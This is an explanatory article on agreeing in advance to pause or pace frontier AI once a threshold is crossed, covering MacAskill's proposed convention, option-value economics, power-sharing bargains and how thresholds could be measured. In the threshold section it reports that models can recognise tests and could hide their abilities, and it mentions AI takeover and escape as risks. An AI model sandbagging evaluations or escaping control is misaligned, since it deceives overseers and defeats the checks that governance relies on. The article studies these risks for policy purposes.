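# Agreeing in advance to slow or pause AI so that hard choices can be made later

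## What it means to agree in advance to buy time

In AI policy, an agreement to buy time is a commitment that governments or companies make now to restrain AI development later, once a stated event has occurred. The parties promise only to slow down or stop for a while and to use that time to make the larger decisions about what should happen next. Most proposals apply to frontier AI, the most capable current models, which a small number of companies build, most of them in the United States and China.

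The idea appeals to people who expect AI to force several lasting decisions in quick succession and doubt that governments could make them well at that speed.

### Why the decisions could arrive so quickly

The supply of human researchers has long limited how fast technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that this supply grows about 4% a year. It estimates that the amount of work AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and better efficiency was making a given level of performance about ten times cheaper to run each year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers do, total research effort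 multiplies each year instead of growing by a few percent.

Extra research effort brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that making a century of progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or close to one doubling a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. That is still a thousand times more than needed after they raised the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for drug trials, scarce laboratory equipment and experiments that can't be sped up. The calculation depends on the premise that AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They call a century of progress in a decade "more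 likely than not".

The speed-up would probably show first in AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and an intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that could follow once AI does most of that research. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that software improvements would feed on themselves and accelerate. AI research has since moved closer to being automated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in August 2026 that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028, but it also acknowledged that full automation might only keep progress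 on its existing trend.

Political decisions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help, but legislators would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote, and a new treaty can take years to negotiate.

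### Decisions that are hard to reverse

A hasty mistake does less damage if people can correct it later. Several decisions that AI may force could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

Until now, every ruler has depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order or change sides. An automated force that obeyed one leader would remove that check. Its loyalty could also outlast the leader, because engineers can store and copy an AI system's values exactly, which nobody can do with soldiers' convictions. Rules about which orders such machines must refuse would therefore have to be in place before the machines exist in large numbers.

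Claims on space raise a similar problem. The Earth intercepts only about two-billionths of the Sun's output, so a country or company that built the first large industry off the planet could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a settled star system may be easier to defend than to seize, in which case the first arrivals could hold it indefinitely. They estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is a small amount of energy for a large industry in space, so little time would pass between the first launch and the last star being claimed.

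The legal status of digital minds is harder still, since nobody knows what would make software conscious. Companies may create vast numbers of AI systems before anyone agrees on whether those systems can suffer. If they can, and the law doesn't protect them, the result could resemble factory farming. But if the law gave every running copy a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would decide elections. Asking the systems whether they are conscious would settle little, because their makers have commercial reasons to train some to seem human and others to deny having interests.

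MacAskill and Moorhouse call such decisions "grand challenges", and their list runs well beyond these examples:

- AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people could take control.
- New weapons could include engineered pathogens, drone swarms and far larger nuclear arsenals.
- A small group could seize power, or a regime could entrench its values for a very long time.
- Competition could reward whichever country or company takes the fewest precautions.
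- AI could spread persuasive falsehoods, or make people so wary that they ignore sound advice.
- Enormous new wealth could reach everyone or only a few.

The list also includes a category for problems that no one has yet imagined. Leaving every problem on the list to a later, wiser AI would not work for those that arrive first. For example, a group that used moderately capable AI to seize a country would also control any AI adviser that came afterwards.

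### The parts of an agreement

Space settlement illustrates the choice between settling an outcome now and buying time. Suppose that states expect to be able to reach other stars within a few decades. They could sign a treaty now that divides the star systems among them in proportion to population. This would settle the outcome, which means fixing now who gets what, or which rules will hold, after advanced AI arrives. A promise between the United States and China to share power, whichever of them builds superintelligence first, would also settle an outcome. Alternatively, the states could agree that once an intelligence explosion has begun, nobody will launch a settling probe beyond the Solar System without wide approval. That treaty would buy time by leaving open who should own the stars.

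Any agreement of the second type has five parts: a threshold, a restraint, a length, a procedure for deciding and a rule for ending.

The threshold is the event, measured or judged, that brings the restraint into force. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of the intelligence explosion at the point when AI has taken over half the labour of machine-learning researchers. For some rules about space, they suggest that the threshold be when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's.

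Restraints vary in severity. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training more capable models. Pacing limits the rate of progress without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours pacing and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Escrow places an existing capability with a holder who may release it only on agreed conditions.

How long a slowdown or pause can last depends partly on the front-runner's lead over the next developer or country, measured in months of progress. If a front-runner with a nine-month lead pauses alone for one month while its rival keeps working at the usual speed, it will still be about eight months ahead. If it paused for ten months, the rival would overtake it.

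The decision procedure sets out who meets during the interval, what evidence they see and how they decide. Without one, the parties may still have the same disagreements when the interval ends.

An agreement can end in several ways. A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. A default rule determines what happens if they reach no decision in time. The ending can also depend on a condition. For example, the model agreement in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) caps the computing power that developers may use to train an AI and raises the cap once a condition is met.

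Two further terms concern whether anyone would keep such a promise. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have employee-like access to an AI company and can check whether it is keeping the agreement. Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach the forbidden capability after leaving the agreement. The old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb, and *AI Breakout Time* applies the same measure to a pause in AI development.

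### MacAskill's convention

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", a short sketch of an agreement with most of these parts. It appears in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, and he offers it as work in progress.

The threshold in the sketch marks the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when it has been reached, guided by benchmarks such as tests of AI systems, figures on AI investment and indicators for the whole economy. MacAskill wants the decision to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover, and before one country has become so much stronger than the rest that ordinary threats, such as a refusal to supply essential equipment, no longer influence it. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see the explosion approaching and AI can be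 of real use in the deliberations.

When the panel declares that the threshold has been reached, the United States would pause frontier AI development for one month, as promised, and convene a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Their delegates would join the discussion, but the United States would probably keep the final say. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, where membership was partly a reward for joining the alliance against the Axis powers and American officials wrote almost all of the charter.

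The convention would then draft treaties on subjects including limits on further AI development, claims on space and ocean resources, new weapons of mass destruction, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, the rights of digital beings, and any other issue that has emerged by then. The parties could extend the convention if a month proved too short. The sketch has no default rule for deadlock.

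MacAskill's main reason is that extra time to think is most valuable just before events speed up, when the signs are clearest, more political leaders take them seriously and AI can help with the work. A declared threshold also turns a gradual process into a single event, which makes it easier for politicians to act and for the public to pressure them. He expects pausing to require little sacrifice, because a country that is well over a month ahead of its rivals can stop for a month and still be ahead. A short pause could lead to a longer one, or to narrower delays such as a freeze on claims in space. Research institutes that know a convention is coming also have a reason to prepare proposals for it.

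### From the 2023 letter to conditional proposals

The best-known early call for delay, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had no trigger of this sort. Its more than 31,000 signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

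The letter set GPT-4 as the upper limit on what laboratories could train. The signatories wanted the pause to begin at once, so they named no future capability that would trigger it. They did quote a conditional version of the idea from OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories replied that this point had come.

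The laboratories did not pause. Amodei later argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of their successors. A conditional pause meets this objection to the timing by waiting until there is something to study. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers stop certain work each time a model fails a set of tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommended a treaty with a similar condition. As the Existential Risk Observatory summarises it in *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*, AI development would pause when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, determine that the risks have become unacceptable.

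Other proposals from 2025 would start restrictions immediately and lift them only when certain conditions are met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while leaving current applications in use. Its limit on training, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, is a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, so it would have constrained leading developers from the first day. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition that lasts at least until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

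By 2026 the automation of AI research had become the favoured trigger. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that society might need "the option to buy time", and IFP turned their request into an if-then rule. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer.

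IFP favours thresholds partly because a conditional rule lets some people who disagree about slowing AI sign the same document, when their disagreement is mainly about what will happen. Those who think AI research will never accelerate dangerously can sign because they expect the rule never to take effect, while those who fear such an acceleration get a commitment in place beforehand. The agreement depends on accurate measurement, since a false alarm would subject the sceptics to restrictions over a danger that never came.

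## Deciding whether to buy time or settle the matter now

Governments that postpone a decision are betting that they will choose better later, and that the choice will still be open to them. That bet makes more sense for some of the decisions AI may force than for others. Economists worked out much of the reasoning in the 1970s, when they asked whether a country should build on wild land now or wait.

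### The value of waiting

A developer can put off clearing a forest but can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower a project's net benefit and so justify restricting the project. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

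The average misleads them because it leaves out what they may learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the argument with two periods. In the first, a landowner either develops a piece of land for good or preserves it. At the start of the second, the owner finds out how much development (D) and preservation (P) are really worth. The advantage of having kept the choice open is the option value:

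Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what owners can expect if they learn which use is better and then choose it. The second is what they can expect if they pick the use with the higher average today. The difference doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, and it is never negative, because owners who have learned something can still do what they would have done anyway. But Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only if owners learn by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, accordingly names three conditions for including this value in a cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

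The same arithmetic applies to a decision about AI. Suppose that governments must choose between two permanent rules. One is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. Suppose also that a pause has a 40% chance of revealing the right answer. If it does, the governments get 100, and if it doesn't, they guess and get 50 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, and the option value is 20. If delayed benefits reduce the value of waiting by 5, it is still worth 65, which is more than the 50 from choosing now.

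The pause might also collapse, for instance because one party cheats. The governments would then decide in a hurry and with less trust, so suppose that their decision is worth only 40. They have paid the 5 either way. If the probability that the pause holds is h, waiting is worth

70h + 40(1 − h) − 5 = 35 + 30h

which is more than 50 only when h is above one half. A government that thinks the pause is more likely to fail than to hold should choose now, even though a successful pause would leave it clearly better off.

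The required reliability rises quickly as the chance of learning the answer falls. If the pause had a 20% chance of revealing the answer, it would need a 75% chance of holding. At 10%, even a pause that was certain to hold would only break even. Whether the choice can be reversed matters just as much. If governments could easily switch rules, they could pick one now and change it when they had more evidence, getting most of the benefit of learning without a pause.

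Nobody knows the real chance of learning. When the delay is meant to make AI safer, that chance depends on how much protection a month of safety research produces, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked through a scenario using numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In this scenario, a company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A regulator lets the company finish up to 12 months late, but also limits the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

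Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that limit. Each halving of the risk takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so meeting the limit would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take all 30 months, and if it were any less productive, no plan could keep both promises.

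The potential gain is still large. In one of Gan's plans, safety research comes first and development then follows its original path. If productivity is about the lowest at which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

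### Why terms fixed now may fit badly

Settling a matter early also means writing terms for a world that the drafters have never seen. Cullen O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* separates three difficulties. Uncertainty is like a coin toss, where everyone knows the possible results but not which will occur. Indeterminacy is like rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has, so nobody can say whether a seven is possible. Unfamiliarity is like knowing that you are going to Uzbekistan but never having been there. Drafters can handle uncertainty by writing a clause for each possible result. They can't do this for results that they can't list or don't understand, and advanced AI may produce both.

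O'Keefe gives the everyday example of a customer who took a long lease on a neon sign, which became useless when war brought restrictions on lighting at night. The customer would have wanted a different contract if he had foreseen this. A treaty that divided star systems by population could go wrong in a similar way. Its drafters would presumably mean the human population, but if later governments decided that digital minds counted as people, a country could enlarge its share by copying software.

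Courts release parties from outdated contracts only in extreme cases. A shipowner need not deliver goods to a port if rebels have unexpectedly threatened to sink every ship heading there. But he must still deliver them at the agreed price if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. A court may excuse him if the loss would be extreme and unreasonable, but not merely because the job has become more expensive. A similar doctrine in international law, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), allows a state to withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. O'Keefe quotes a legal scholar who found that nobody had ever invoked it successfully in court. States that signed an ill-suited AI treaty would probably have to comply with it, break it or persuade the others to renegotiate.

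O'Keefe recommends that parties agree now to be bound by certain decisions made later, when more is known, and that they set standards now to limit those decisions. The simplest legal tool of this kind is an option. For example, a landowner offers to sell for $5,000 and accepts $100 for a promise to keep the offer open for thirty days. The buyer can use that time to inspect the land, but can only accept or reject the terms offered. An agreement to buy time also leaves the terms open. This makes it more adaptable, but gives more discretion to whoever is strongest when the parties meet to set them.

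MacAskill uses similar reasoning against people who would rather regulate each issue as soon as possible than plan a convention. He calls their approach the most compelling alternative to his own, since even minimal rules might discourage racing and the theft of model weights. But governments that settled everything now would give up the advantages he sees in waiting for the threshold, such as clearer evidence and help from AI. He also expects a scheduled convention to produce more early regulation, because drafters of a new constitution often do most of their work well before the constitutional convention meets.

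Buying time is a good answer when people know too little to decide wisely. On some issues, though, agreement may be possible only while people lack that knowledge.

### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

Some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the parties have to make them before they find out. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Fin Moorhouse applies this idea to AI in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026).

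His main example concerns the United States and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the leader could take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would have 1. Alternatively, they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. Each country's expected number of units is almost the same either way, but most governments would mind falling from 5,000 units to 1 far more than they would enjoy rising from 5,000 to 10,000.

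Moorhouse models this with logarithmic utility, under which every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and one unit has a utility of 0. A gamble with an even chance of each has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an equal split would give it 5,000.

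The gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. If the leader's chance of winning is p, its gamble is worth a guaranteed 10^(4p) units to it, and the other country's is worth 10^(4(1 − p)). The gain that a deal can share out is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts.

| Leader's chance of winning | Sure amount worth as much to the leader as racing | Sure amount worth as much to its rival | Gain left to share |
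|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

With a 90% chance of winning, the leader would still take 5,000 units over its gamble. Above about 92% it would refuse, because the gamble would be worth more to it than half the total. Some deal remains possible at any odds short of certainty, but at 99% the leader would insist on at least 91% of the total.

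Moorhouse shows that delay shrinks the average gain from a deal, even when the country that is behind might see its odds improve. Suppose that the leader has an 80% chance, which leaves about 8,410 units to share. News then moves its chance to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The gain would be 3,690 in the first case and about 9,580 in the second, for an average of roughly 6,630. The average is lower because the gain falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move closer. The leader might still prefer to hold out for a bigger share, but its rival could offer it enough to sign today and leave both better off.

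These results depend heavily on how much each government dislikes risk. A government that cared only about its average payoff would reject an equal split if its chance of winning were above one half. Moorhouse also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 units, and there would not be enough for both. Rivals in an arms race are often overconfident, so a deal could fail even when the true odds are even. The main obstacle Moorhouse sees is that a country that later became strong enough to take everything would have good reason to break its word.

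He describes two other kinds of early deal that private individuals could make. In the first, two people insure each other against uncertainty about future wealth. Suppose Annie and Bob will either both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with even odds, and only Bob minds the risk. If Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case and she promises him 8 in the bad case, her average rises from 55 to 66. The deal also raises the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his uncertain prospect from 31.6 units to 35.5. In the second kind of deal, people who would want more resources if a particular moral view proved correct could trade with people who don't care either way, and a trusted AI would eventually judge whether the view is correct. Neither deal is possible once the answer is known.

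### Does a pause keep the odds uncertain?

A pause could preserve the conditions for a power-sharing deal. If the United States and China stopped training more capable models while they were roughly level, neither could race to a 95% chance of winning while their diplomats talked. They would then lose much less by negotiating for a month than they would during a race.

Even so, the parties would keep learning who was likely to win. Inspectors who checked that data centres were idle would also see how many chips each side had. Shared test results would show whose models were better. Unless the agreement also covered construction, new chip factories and power stations would favour whichever country built faster. Research on how quickly AI would improve after the pause would show both sides how much a given lead was worth. On Moorhouse's assumptions, any such news reduces the expected gain from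 a deal, whichever country it favours.

The expert panel in MacAskill's plan could also recognize too late that the threshold had been reached. One country might then already have better than a 92% chance when the convention met.

Countries that want to share power should therefore agree on the shares before the pause or in its first days, when they have not yet exchanged much evidence. Other subjects can wait longer. For example, research into whether digital minds can suffer would improve the law on their status but reveal little about which country was going to win.

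### Limits on early deals

People who sign early can make mistakes they never recover from. Moorhouse gives the example of the vouchers the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, each one a share of the national wealth. Inflation was extreme and few people understood shares, so most sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes. Someone who signed away a claim on the resources of space today might understand it no better than those Russians understood their vouchers, and might be unable to earn the money back if AI had replaced most paid work.

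He suggests several guardrails:

- Only people who pass a demanding test of understanding could make such deals.
- A court or an agreed AI model could later void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it, given what it was possible to know at the time.
- Nobody could commit more than a fixed fraction of their future claims, such as 10%.
- The deals could settle who owns resources without settling how the owners may use them.

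The cap looks the most dependable of these because, even if the other safeguards fail, a person who makes the worst possible bargain keeps 90% of their claim. Voiding rules are harder to apply, since the judge has to distinguish a bad decision from a sensible gamble that failed. If losers could escape their deals too easily, nobody would want to insure them. States could also limit a deal's duration, but the stronger party would then get better terms at each renewal.

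### The cost of delay

The worked example counted the pause as a loss of 5, but some people think the loss from delaying AI would be enormous. About 170,000 people die each day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure diseases and reverse ageing. On that view, building it is like a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and postponing the operation is also risky.

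Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If ageing ended and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching lengthens the average life as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

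The case for haste is weaker once waiting can make the launch safer. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In this formula, p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With an initial risk of 20%, there is no point in waiting if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because progress is too slow. The best delay is about eight months if it removes 10% a year and about two and a half years if it removes 50%. At 99%, the best delay falls to under ten months because the work removes most of the risk in that time.

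Safety research would probably speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers could then test it directly and use it to help with the work. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects rapid gains for the first weeks or months, slower ones for about a year and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. This favours an agreement that takes effect at a late threshold over an immediate halt.

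If a one-month pause delayed every cure by a month, about 5 million more people would die before the cures arrived. That is roughly 0.06% of the world's population, so on this count the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. For a one-year pause, the threshold is about 0.75 points. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that the cures would work immediately and reach everybody. Bostrom's formula requires a larger reduction in risk to justify a short pause, because it uses a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, about three times the world's present death rate.

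Much longer delays need a much larger reduction in risk to be worthwhile. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, around 620 million people, or about 7.5% of the population, would die during the extra ten years. Someone who puts the danger of rushing at 75%, the figure in the scenario behind Gan's numbers, could still think the delay worthwhile, but it would be a very bad exchange for someone who puts the danger at 5%.

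In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. According to a note in the online version, he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but dropped it for length. That analysis would probably have favoured longer waits, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. A lower death rate during the wait would also favour a longer delay. If ordinary medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a fifty-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

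Even among people alive today, interests differ. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, called the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of living to 65, which suggests he and Bostrom disagree mainly about the size of the risk.

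### A test for sorting the issues

Each issue on the agenda can go through four questions:

1. Could governments correct a mistake cheaply? If so, they should decide now and revise the rule as they learn.
2. Would waiting teach them something that could change their decision, and is the pause likely to hold for long enough? If either answer is no, postponing the decision gains them little.
3. Would waiting also reveal who is going to win? If so, they should agree on at least part of the matter beforehand.
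4. Could someone settle the matter by force or by getting there first while the talks continue? If so, postponement needs a temporary ban to go with it.

Applied to some of the decisions that AI may force, the questions give different answers:

| Decision | What waiting would teach | Danger in the meantime | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI profits | How large the profits are | Small, since legislators can change the rates | Decide now and revise |
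| Orders that automated soldiers must refuse | Little about the principle | Whoever commands them no longer has a reason to agree | Settle now |
| Ownership of other star systems | What they are worth and who has a fair claim | The first arrivals keep them | Postpone, and ban launches |
| Legal status of digital minds | Perhaps whether they can suffer | Companies create them in vast numbers | Postpone, and limit the numbers |
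| Division of power between the United States and China | Which of them would win | The leader stops needing a deal | Settle a minimum now |

The last case is the hardest because both arguments apply to it. An equal split agreed today might suit the world of 2040 very badly, but a country that waits may find that its rival no longer wants to talk. The two countries could settle only a minimum now, for example by guaranteeing each other 10% of future resources and leaving the other 80% open. In Moorhouse's example, the winner would then have at most 9,000 units and the loser at least 1,000. At even odds, each side would value that prospect as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 if they race. The leader would also keep accepting this deal for much longer than an equal split, until its chance of winning passed about 98%.

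## Choosing the threshold that starts the clock

The timing of the pause matters a great deal, because a front-runner has reason to bargain only while it might still lose. In MacAskill's sketch, the pause must start before any country dominates or AI becomes very dangerous, but only once the need for it is clear and AI can help with the talks.

The demands conflict because an AI system good enough to help delegates draft a treaty is also closer to being dangerous. Suppose AI has just become a useful adviser, and after another twelve months of progress at the old pace the front-runner could ignore everyone else. Governments would have a year to start their pause at that pace, but only three months if AI research were running four times as fast.

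### What governments could measure

Six kinds of threshold are available, and each has its own weaknesses:

| Threshold | Who could game it | Who could dispute it | How late it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Developers who hide training runs or split them up | Few people, since it is a count | Before the model exists |
| Benchmark scores | Developers who train for the tests, or a model that recognises them | Anyone who doubts that the tests resemble real work | After the research behind the model |
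| Speed-up of AI research | The company that holds the data | Outsiders who can't see the data, or who credit extra staff and chips | After several new models |
| Economic indicators | Companies that change how they count revenue | Economists who see other causes | After the models have reached customers |
| Incidents | Whoever can conceal one | The developer that others blame | After the harm |
| Verdict of a panel | Whoever appoints the members or controls their evidence | Any party that dislikes the verdict | As late as its evidence, unless it may use forecasts |

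Computing power gives the earliest warning because a developer has to assemble the chips before it can train anything. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a training run of a given size will achieve after two years what would have taken nine times the computing power at the start.

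Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, and any party can rerun a public test, but scores have become a worse guide as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. High scores can exaggerate a model's usefulness. In one study among METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests. Scores can also understate ability. METR's researchers found that recent models could increasingly tell tests of their values from tests of their abilities, often because a setting looked fake. A model that recognised an ability test could hide what it can do, and a company that wanted to avoid a pause might not look hard for the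 deception.

Economic indicators are difficult to fake on a large scale, but they can suggest an acceleration that isn't happening. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the rise came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year while the other grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from about 4.2-fold in the first year to 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated.

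An incident, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, is much easier to explain to voters than a growth rate. But a threshold based on incidents starts the clock only after the harm, and the first clear incident might be too large to recover from. The developer may also hold the only records of what happened.

Governments can also act without an agreed threshold. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts that order with a pause on terms defined beforehand, which would stop work on the next model instead of withdrawing the last one. A rival country would have little reason to match such an order if it had no notice of it and no say in its terms.

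MacAskill would leave the decision to a panel guided by benchmarks and economic figures. A panel can weigh conflicting indicators and examine confidential evidence. It can also act on a forecast, which is impossible with a fixed number. But experts may be slow to see an acceleration coming. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up in 2026, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

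### What counts as a doubling

The speed of AI research is the most natural thing to measure, since an intelligence explosion would begin with that research speeding up, but it is easy to define badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains an unusually detailed definition.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the old rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The old rate means both the progress Anthropic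 would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

An earlier wording of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, because some readers thought it could mean doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different thresholds. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so together they grow ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

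Researchers would have to work faster still, because they also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally. Under that assumption, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the pace of labour, so researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the pace of discovery. Cotra estimated that they would need to work four to nine times as fast at the start of a doubling, and perhaps ten times as fast after several months, once they had used up the easier ideas. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, staff who worked four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

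Under Cotra's assumption and the policy's growth figures, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only about 20%. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore come much earlier than one of doubled progress, and could be a good early warning if anyone could measure productivity.

So far the measurements are poor. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff have said informally that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Staff would also have a reason to answer inaccurately if they knew their answers could halt their own work.

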